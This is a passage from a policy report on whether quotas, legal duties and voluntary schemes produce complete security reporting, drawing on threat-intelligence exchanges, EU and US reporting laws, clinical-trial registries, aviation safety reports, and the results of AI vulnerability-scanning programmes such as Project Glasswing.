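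### Do quotas buy quality?

A security company can meet a daily quota without giving much away. It can forward samples that others probably have already. It can send many versions of the same malware, since changing one byte of a file gives it a new fingerprint and makes it technically unique. It can also save surplus samples from a busy week and release them gradually, by which time attackers may have moved on. If the exchange awards points for context, the company can attach the same vague labels to everything.

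Scoring deals with some of this by giving points for novelty, which discourages duplicates, and for speed, which discourages hoarding. Attaching the sender's name to each item lets other members complain about poor material. Naming would probably deter some ISAC members, who can report anonymously, but the Alliance's members mostly report attacks on their customers, so being named does not embarrass them.

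AMTSO encourages members of its exchange, the Real-Time Threat List, to send at least 200 malicious samples a day, and gives full access to the feed to those who do. AMTSO (2025) reported about 75,000 new samples a month, roughly what a dozen members would supply by just meeting that quota. About 90% of the samples proved to be malicious, and about 30% of new threats appeared there before anywhere else. These figures come from AMTSO's own members, but they suggest that a quota can produce a reasonably useful feed. They also imply that thousands of samples a month were not confirmed threats and that most of the threats were already known elsewhere. Some contributors evidently send low-value samples, since AMTSO contacts those who do.

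The feed also gets samples from national computer emergency teams, which are not members and have no quota. They send between 225 and 800 a week, according to AMTSO's *RTTL whitepaper* (2025). That is less than 5% of the total, but AMTSO considers their contributions vital and advertises them to members as unique. An exchange may gain more by adding organisations that see different attacks than by getting more samples from existing members.

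Stricter quality checks can exclude useful contributions. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. The coalition automatically checked submitted web domains against VirusTotal before adding them to its public blocklist. This kept false alarms low, but it also excluded many of the volunteers' own submissions because few scanners recognised them yet. Only 1.4 to 3.6% of the domains on the list were related to COVID-19. These were the most valuable, because existing detection systems already recognised only 25.1% of them when the coalition published them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

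An exchange can therefore reward items that nobody else has reported, which lets in more worthless items, or require confirmation from other members, which favours what they already know. The Alliance's five points for novelty lean towards the first approach, while the coalition's check leaned towards the second. An exchange can avoid this choice only by having a person examine each new item, and people cannot examine millions of items a month.

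Contributors also tend to send whatever is easiest to collect. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence: Does It Really Help?* (Jin et al., 2024) examined about six million items from ten public sources, covering 2014 to 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that a defender could use to detect an attack, and 19% of the entries describing attackers contained incorrect information. About 72% of the web addresses appeared no later than they did on VirusTotal, but malware signatures arrived significantly later. The study was not about quotas, so padding to meet a quota cannot explain this pattern. A quota based on volume would probably strengthen it by rewarding contributors for what they already do.

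Even complete and honest sharing of indicators has limits. For *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), Thomas and colleagues, mostly at Google, studied 45 million internet addresses used to abuse six Google services over two weeks. They found that each service could have stopped an average of 14% of its abuse by using the others' lists. Blocking every listed address would also have shut out far too many legitimate users, because innocent people often share an address with an infected machine. Google owned all six services, so no service was withholding data from the others. Banks that face the same criminals would probably gain more from sharing than a video site and an email service do, but even perfect compliance with a sharing rule would leave most attacks to other defences.

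### What carries over to model access

A large security company has millions of threat indicators and loses little by sharing some of them. A company loses much more by sharing a flaw in its own product, so the Alliance's success with indicators is weak evidence about whether the same method would get companies to share flaws.

Suppose an AI developer required every user to report ten flaws a quarter. If the scanner company ran the model and found forty minor flaws in open-source libraries and two serious ones in its own product, it could comply fully by reporting ten of the minor ones. Hospitals that use its scanners would learn nothing about the serious flaws. A utility that searched just as hard but found only three flaws would break the rule.

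Padding would also do more damage in an exchange of flaw reports than in an exchange of indicators. An extra malware sample takes up a little storage, but a trivial flaw report takes up a maintainer's time and could delay repairs to dangerous flaws.

A developer could avoid this by requiring users to report every serious flaw, with no minimum number. But that rule is harder to check than a quota, because the exchange would have to know what users found and did not send, as well as what they sent. None of these exchanges solved that problem. VirusTotal avoided it by asking for a scanner, and Microsoft avoids much of it because it already knows about the flaws its partners must report on.

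VirusTotal's approach might work for other people's code. A developer that required users to scan certain open-source libraries could have confirmed flaws sent straight to the maintainers with draft patches. Most of the effort would go into the initial setup, as it does for a scanner on VirusTotal. This would not address flaws in the scanner company's own product, where a report on results like MAPP's would fit better. The company could be required to state, thirty days after confirming a serious flaw, whether it had fixed the flaw and told its customers that the update was urgent.

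MAPP's tiers may be the easiest part to copy. An AI developer that hesitated to cut off a bank could still routinely give users with a good record the next model five weeks earlier. But it would have to judge that record by something better than the number of reports.

The precedents are least encouraging about sharing methods. Cylance gave up the verdicts because it did not want to reveal its technology, and even CrowdStrike opened only part of its system. A consultancy that sells its skill at finding flaws would face the same choice about its methods, and could turn to a rival model if it refused to share them.

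## Do legal duties to report produce complete reports?

Legal duties usually bring in reports that would not otherwise exist, but many arrive late and some never arrive. The best measurements come from medicine. A US law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to submit the results of certain clinical trials to a public registry. By September 2019, organisations had submitted 41% of the required results by the deadline and 64% in total. Nobody can calculate these percentages for security laws, because outsiders rarely know what a company had to report.

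### Security laws start with the attack

Suppose the bank tells no one about the PDF flaw it found, and a year later criminals find the same flaw and use it to break into a hospital through an office scanner. Two European laws and one American law deal with reporting such attacks. None would have required the bank to report the flaw when its engineers confirmed it, because their deadlines start only when something has gone wrong.

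A European hospital would come under NIS2, an EU directive that covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including health, energy and transport. The hospital must tell a national authority or computer emergency team about any incident that causes or could cause severe disruption to its services, large financial losses or considerable harm to other people.

The scanner's maker would come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that connect to another device or network (*Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already using and severe incidents that affect the security of their products (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). They file on a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The website was running within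 days of the deadline (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The manufacturer must also warn affected users, so other hospitals with the same scanner should hear about the attack.

An American hospital may eventually have to report under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The table lists the main terms of the three laws.

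| Law | What must be reported | Deadlines | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Significant incidents at covered organisations | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72, final report a month later | Fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations | In force through national laws, many of them late |
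| Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws under attack and severe incidents affecting products | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72; for a flaw, final report 14 days after a fix | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |
| CIRCIA | Substantial incidents and ransom payments at critical infrastructure | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for ransoms | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit | Awaiting a final rule |

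All three have started slowly. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. That November, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline, and it formally warned 19 of them again in May 2025.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty took effect on time, but its article on fines, like most of its other provisions, is not due to take effect until December 2027. For fifteen months, then, manufacturers apparently have a duty to report without the fines meant to enforce it. Some may not know about the duty. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (Greenbone, 2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Greenbone sells security products to such firms and has an interest in alarming them, but ignorance on anything like that scale would cause many missed reports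 even if nobody chose to hide anything.

Congress passed CIRCIA after attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline exposed the limits of voluntary reporting, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The law left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

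The main dispute has been over how much reporting to require. CISA's 2024 proposal for cyber incident reporting covered more than 300,000 organisations. Companies objected that it covered too many organisations, required victims to submit sensitive information, and defined incidents so broadly that CISA would be flooded with reports of minor ones, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). An AI developer that made users report everything the model flags would invite the same objections.

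One provision of the Cyber Resilience Act comes much closer to a duty to share what a model finds. From December 2027, a manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever maintains the component, whether or not anyone has attacked it, and share any fix it has written. The scanner company would therefore have to tell the PDF library's maintainer about the flaw and provide its patch. The duty probably wouldn't cover the bank, because it uses the library on its own website and does not sell a product containing it. Making sharing a condition of model access would in effect extend the duty to users like the bank.

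### Missing reports leave no trace

Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published the number of reports filed in the first three months of the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty. CIRCIA has produced no mandatory reports. Under NIS2, national authorities send ENISA anonymous summaries every three months, but the number of reported incidents doesn't measure how many occurred. If a country's total rises by half, its hospitals may have suffered more attacks, or they may have learned about the law.

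From July 2022, FBI agents spent about seven months inside the computer network of Hive, a ransomware gang, where they could see whom the gang had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. Most of those victims had no legal duty to report to the FBI, so the figure is better evidence about voluntary reporting than about compliance with a mandate. The low rate is still striking because ransomware victims know they have been attacked and could use help, which gives them more reason to report than a bank that finds an unexploited flaw in someone else's software library.

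The FBI could measure how much went unreported only because it had obtained a private list, as Moore and Clayton had in their study of phishing. Regulators enforcing these three laws will not usually have such a list.

### Clinical trials, where outsiders can count

Organisations that run drug and device trials in the United States must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and enter the date they finish collecting the main measurements. For most trials beyond the earliest stage, the sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) must submit the results within a year of that date. Congress passed the law in 2007, but the rule that settled which trials it covered took effect only in 2017, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

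DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and wrote software that applied the rule's definitions to each of its 316,342 trials. They excluded trials with official permission to delay reporting and trials whose entries were too incomplete to show whether results were due. That left 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019.

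| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median delay was 424 days, so a typical late report was not very late. But the share of reports submitted on time had stopped improving by July 2018, only six months after the first deadlines.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. They found no record of any fine or other enforcement of the rule. When they asked about this, an FDA analyst replied in May 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance without legal action.

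This is an extreme case of the problem with *p* × *V*, the expected penalty for concealment. Anyone with a computer could detect a missing report, and the potential fines were large enough to outweigh almost any cost of filing, but sponsors had little reason to expect to be fined. Compliance was incomplete, but it did not fall to zero without fines, so most sponsors evidently had other reasons to file.

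Capacity seems to have been one factor. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly twelve times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. A large drug company has staff whose job is to file these reports, while a university researcher with one trial may not know about the deadline. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, perhaps because companies that missed the deadline had more often done so deliberately.

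FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to owe results had submitted none, compared with 36.2% in 2019. The improvement may not be real, because the two analyses selected trials differently and old trials have had longer to catch up. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for hiding unfavourable results, though the 2019 figures suggest that universities and government agencies were late more often than companies.

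An FDA spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* said that public notices and fines might follow. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent noncompliance letters, sent in October, went to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex. At that rate, a sponsor that ignored its reminder would still face little risk of enforcement.

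The law probably did increase reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that British universities had put on the same registry. The US law covered almost none of them. In October 2020, 89.6% of the trials past the one-year mark had no results on the registry. The comparison is rough, because British universities had less reason to use an American website and universities report less than companies anyway. But those differences don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 90% and 36%.

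Some of the missing results were also public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. 46% had summary results in a registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. Similarly, a bank could tell the PDF library's maintainer about the flaw but never fill in the AI developer's form. The hospital would still get its patch, even though the bank would be in breach of its duty to report.

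The FDA can also approve a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies, an arrangement closer to conditional model access. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported in July 2026 that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined, and had published most of the results. In September, Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of studies behind schedule. These findings are compatible because the first concerns whether companies finish their studies and the second whether they finish on time. A late study still has much of its value for a drug that stays on the market for decades, but a report of the PDF flaw has very little value if it arrives after the criminals have found the flaw.

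### Promises to share research data

Many scientific journals require authors to state whether other researchers can have their data. Most often, they say the data are available "on reasonable request", a promise that resembles a best-efforts clause.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether researchers who offer to share their data do so. They checked every article that 333 journals from one publisher published in January 2019. In 1,792 of these, the authors offered to share data, and the researchers wrote to ask for it. Only 254 authors (14%) replied, and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data. The researchers concluded that authors who had promised to share data did so no more often than authors who had not.

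Their figure is probably at the low end, because they were strangers asking authors to take part in a study, and some recipients who ignored the survey might have helped a colleague. In *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, researchers seeking brain-imaging data for particular analyses got replies to 52% of their requests and useful material from 29%. They did better with authors they knew. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* had a response rate of 54% from authors in prominent journals. Even so, a researcher who relied on these promises would usually go without the data.

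Requiring researchers to state their plans for sharing data may not lead them to share more of it. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials published before medical editors adopted a policy on data sharing with 65 published afterwards. None of the earlier papers described plans for sharing data, while 11 of the later ones did. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. Five of the later papers offered data by email, but the researchers could not reach any of their authors by the procedure described. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the policy increased sharing.

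A best-efforts clause in a model-access agreement would be harder to test than a journal's data policy. A scientist who wants data knows that the data exist and whom to ask, but the hospital does not know that the bank has found a flaw in the PDF library, so it cannot ask about it.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

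The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to it.

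Suppose a pilot descends below the assigned altitude because a chart is confusing. The pilot describes the mistake to NASA, whose analysts may call with questions. The analysts then remove anything that identifies the pilot and send back the date-stamped part of the form with the pilot's name. NASA can alert the chart's publisher, and it adds the anonymous account to a public database.

If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, the pilot can show the stamped slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, the mistake was not deliberate, and the pilot has a clean record for the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

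Nobody punishes pilots for staying silent, so this voluntary scheme relies on giving them a benefit that makes reporting worthwhile. That benefit exists only because the FAA punishes pilots for mistakes it discovers. If the FAA stopped, pilots would have only their concern for safety as a reason to file.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people trust the system and find it worth using. That total doesn't show what share of mistakes they report. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake if they think a controller noticed it, and two pilots may report the same event. If reports of altitude errors doubled, flying might have become more dangerous, or the FAA might have bought radar that detects more of them. NASA warns users of the database not to infer from it how common a problem is.

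Incomplete reporting hardly matters for many hazards. For example, one report about a confusing chart is enough to get it corrected, and if all ten banks find the PDF flaw, the maintainer needs to hear from only one. Incomplete reporting does more damage when only one party finds a flaw, as when the scanner company searches its own private code.

### Applying the lessons to model access

Unlike in the other cases, outsiders can see who owes a clinical trial report before anyone knows what it will contain, because sponsors register trials at the start. Outsiders can then see when results are missing. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute uses the registry to run a public tracker of overdue trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publish one. An AI developer could copy this by having users register each scan before they start it, listing the code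 they will examine and the date they expect to finish. Publishing the full register would show attackers where to look for new flaws, so the developer or an ISAC could keep it private and publish only each user's record of filing on time.

Such a register would reveal less than the one for trials. Every completed trial has a result, but a scan may find no flaws. The register would expose a bank that failed to file a report, but not one that falsely reported finding no flaws.

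Compliance is also easier to check when the deadline runs from a public date. A trial's due date is based on a date that the sponsor has publicly entered and is legally responsible for. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the 24 hours begin when the manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are using a flaw. Outsiders can rarely establish when that happened, and a manufacturer can delay it by not investigating thoroughly. A sharing obligation that begins when the bank's engineers confirm a flaw has the same weakness. The developer could instead require a report 30 days after every registered scan, listing confirmed flaws and serious candidates that nobody has checked. This would solve only part of the problem, because urgent flaws would still need a shorter deadline that starts from an event outsiders can't see.

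Developers can threaten to withdraw access, but the FDA also had a severe penalty, and its restraint suggests that regulators hesitate to impose one on organisations they deal with every day. A smaller, automatic penalty, such as a lower usage limit until an overdue report arrives, would probably be more credible than the threat of expulsion. Developers should also help users report. If small hospitals miss deadlines for the same reason as small trial sponsors, having the model draft their reports may do more good than fining them. Government users would need particular attention, given the US government's record of reporting its own trials, and developers would find them especially hard to punish.

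A developer has least to offer in protecting the reporter. It could promise not to punish a user who reports a flaw late but before anyone else does, much as the FAA does not penalize a pilot who files a report within ten days. It could also have users report to an independent body, as pilots report to NASA. But it cannot stop customers from suing the scanner company or a regulator from investigating it.

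Legislators can do more to protect companies that report. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act both provide that reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA goes further and generally bars government bodies from taking regulatory action on information they obtained solely from a company's report. The European protection is weaker than it looks. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that national emergency teams may pass some of what they receive to the authorities that enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. A scanner company that reports a flaw in its own product may therefore trigger an investigation of itself, much like a pilot confessing to the FAA in 1975, while the bank does not take that risk when it reports a flaw in somebody else's library.

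## What have the model-access programmes produced and shared so far?

Project Glasswing's partners have found at least 129,000 flaws with Anthropic's Mythos models. Outsiders can track only a much smaller set, which Anthropic itself found in open-source code. Maintainers have patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some partners have also published results and methods, though no rule required them to.

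### What partners found in their own systems

Glasswing partners search mainly their own software, which they can repair themselves. Anthropic separately scans open-source projects, which others have to repair. The two kinds of result should be reported separately, because a number that looks poor for one may be irrelevant to the other.

Anthropic published the first figures for partners on 22 May, about six weeks after the launch. It said that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, more than 10,000 in all. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

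Anthropic gave few details, to avoid exposing flaws that users had not yet patched. Some of what it did publish was of little use to other defenders. For example, Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The update doesn't describe the signs that revealed the fraud, which other banks would want to know.

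Anthropic published the next total on 6 October in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, said partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. Across both groups, more than 33,000 flaws had so far been rated high or critical.

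The thirteenfold increase between the two announcements overstates any gain in partners' productivity, because the May figure counted only serious flaws, the October figure counts all of them, and about 150 more organisations joined in June. The fairest comparison is between the 10,000 serious flaws of May and the 33,000 of October. This is still inexact, because the 33,000 includes some of Anthropic's own finds and leaves out flaws that nobody had yet rated.

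Anthropic called the October figure a likely undercount because it came from "survey data from only a subset of Glasswing partners", according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Either it did not ask every partner, or some did not answer. Either way, the company that built the model and chose its users had no complete count or list of what they had found with it.

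Applying the multiplier to the 129,000 gives about 645,000 flaws, or some 3,200 for each of roughly 200 organisations. Cloudflare had found 2,000 by May, so that average isn't absurd, but Cloudflare has far more code than most. The estimate also depends on how the partners in the survey differ from the rest. The multiplier would be too high if firms with impressive results were keener to answer, or too low if firms with the most embarrassing code were less keen.

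Requiring partners to send Anthropic one number each quarter would have filled this gap with almost no effort and without revealing a single flaw. But it would not have protected anybody. The hospital in the earlier examples needs to know that its scanners have an urgent update, which it can't learn from a total. A count of verified flaws also doesn't show how many the partners have repaired, and the Reuters report does not give that figure.

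### What Anthropic found in open-source code

The open-source results are easier to check because Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks them from discovery to repair. Anthropic's models first flag possible vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Others go to maintainers without this review, often because a maintainer has asked for everything the model flagged.

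A ledger accompanies the totals, with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the entry. The entry shows a severity rating after Anthropic has told the maintainer about the flaw, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends.

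By 22 May the models had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that they rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as rated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The table covers flaws of every severity and uses May figures from Anthropic's dashboard, as preserved in a mailing-list post.

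| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every new patch it learned of, so the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled.

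In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90 days it allowed maintainers, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch in November, more than two months after their 90 days ran out. Anthropic has since dropped some reports as duplicates, so the true share could be lower.

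Anthropic has also fallen behind on its own reporting. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has yet to report many flaws that it or the firms have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic has a detailed disclosure policy, a large budget and good reason to look diligent, yet it would probably have breached a sharing obligation that required it to report each flaw within a month of confirming it. A hospital or a small utility would find such a rule even harder to meet.

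### The argument over 217 fixes

After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, criticised the project more fully in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 fixed. He also traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

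VulnCheck copied the totals correctly but interpreted several of them in the least favourable way. The 37,966 figure is the number of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Dividing the number of fixes by this total therefore counts false alarms as unfixed flaws.

The figure of 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's count was 629, which includes every patch Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and took it as a sign of careless records. Publishing two counts of repairs that differ by a factor of about three is at least confusing.

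The figure of 7,349 public findings overstates how much Anthropic has shared. Outsiders can read far fewer, because many of the entries show only a hash, perhaps with a severity rating.

Cornelißen's main reply is that the ledger leaves out whatever partners find and fix in their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos, more than all the ledger's "fixed" entries together. The CVE count has a similar gap, because the catalogue mainly covers products that other people install. A flaw in a bank's private code or Cloudflare's internal systems would rarely get an entry. Cornelißen has a small stake in the subject, since his site runs its own AI scanning project.

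The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence for or against the programmes' effectiveness. Attackers may have had no interest in the flaws, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers noticed, which was the programmes' aim.

Garrity (2026) makes a stronger case about severity in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which compares the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer might play down a flaw to avoid embarrassment, but the outside firms also lowered many of Claude's ratings. A sharing obligation limited to serious flaws would therefore cover nearly twice as many if it used the model's ratings instead of the maintainers'.

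### What partners published without a duty

Some partners have shared much more than totals. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the company approached the work and what it found, and gives other projects advice on doing the same. Mozilla was also frank about the model's limits. The model made it faster to find 271 bugs, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as having seen no bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher".

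Cloudflare ran Mythos on more than fifty of its code repositories and published an account of what the models did well and badly, and how the process around them would have to change before a firm could use them at scale.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, released a reusable design called the Foundry Security Spec. According to Techzine, one AI agent in the design looks for flaws, another checks the results and filters out false alarms, and a separate component tracks which parts of the environment nobody has examined yet. Cisco describes it as a blueprint that each user must adapt, not a ready-to-use tool. That makes it useful to a scanner manufacturer with software engineers but of little use to a hospital's two-person IT team.

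Partners have also shared some methods through Anthropic. By May, the tools that Anthropic offered to qualifying customers' security teams included instructions that partners had written for the model. This is the clearest sign that partners did some of the sharing described in the launch announcement, though it doesn't show how many took part.

Mozilla, Cloudflare and Cisco published methods, which is less surprising because none of them makes most of its money by searching other people's code for flaws, as a consultancy might. Mozilla gives its browser away, Cloudflare sells a network service and Cisco sells equipment.

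The companies also had something to gain from sharing. Firefox's code is open, so Mozilla would have had trouble hiding its repairs. Cloudflare and Cisco sell security, and a detailed account of a successful search is good advertising. Cisco tells customers that taking part in Glasswing and in Daybreak, an OpenAI programme, gives it the insight customers need to deal with AI threats, and it promises to keep sharing what it learns. This fits Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which firms share because sharing makes customers willing to pay more. Because Cisco takes part in both programmes, its lessons may come partly from either developer's models.

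All this suggests that a developer can get a fair amount of material from firms that have good results and a reason to show them, even without requiring them to share it. But these firms choose what to publish, and they tend to write about flaws they have already fixed. A company that found an alarming flaw in an old product and put off fixing it would not write a blog post about it.

### The queue for repairs

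In the May update, Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them.

Repairs go much faster when the finder owns the code. Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, three weeks before the May update. In that time, the product's customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic says businesses were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure. The businesses could also choose what to scan and when, so they were presumably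 ready to do the repairs.

Checking the findings is also slow. When Anthropic published *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) on 8 October, the models had flagged more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects free, regular scans on request, and maintainers sort through the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk.

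Asking maintainers first is better than sending them reports they don't want, but it also moves much of the work of checking from Anthropic to them. Weak checking had already made extra work in May for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. They spent hours on five "confirmed" flaws that Mythos had found and were left with one, of low severity. By November, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision.

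According to Cornelißen, since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. A bank that found a medium-severity flaw in curl could therefore no longer report it to the project privately.

The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. The dashboard's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, however, saw the increase as confirmation of its warning that other people would find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Anthropic found many duplicates among flaws it had already reported, so some maintainers had evidently received the same bug from Anthropic more than once. It removed these duplicates from its November totals.

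Other evidence supports VulnCheck's warning. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The delay in reporting wasted some of Anthropic's effort but did no obvious harm, though it would have done a lot if the other finders had been criminals.

### Which kinds of sharing would help?

If every Glasswing partner started reporting all the flaws it found in open-source code, the first effect would be a longer queue for maintainers, who already patch far fewer flaws than they hear about. A two-line report of the bank's PDF flaw might sit behind hundreds of others, some of them false alarms rated as severe, and the hospital would be no safer while it waited.

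A tested patch would help much more, because it does work that maintainers lack the labour to do. The bank's engineers have to repair their own copy of the library anyway, and running the repaired copy on the bank's website shows whether the patch breaks anything. Maintainers would still have to review the patch. The Hacker News cites warnings from two security companies, 1Password and Veracode, that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

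Proof that a flaw is real also saves time. Cornelißen's scanning project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that the maintainer can reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits his team's practice of checking each report before sharing it. This isn't a fair comparison with Anthropic's 12%, because a small team can pick responsive projects and follow up every report by hand. Still, the difference is large and consistent with curl's experience. A sharing obligation should probably require a reproducible demonstration with every flaw report, even though this would reduce the number of reports.

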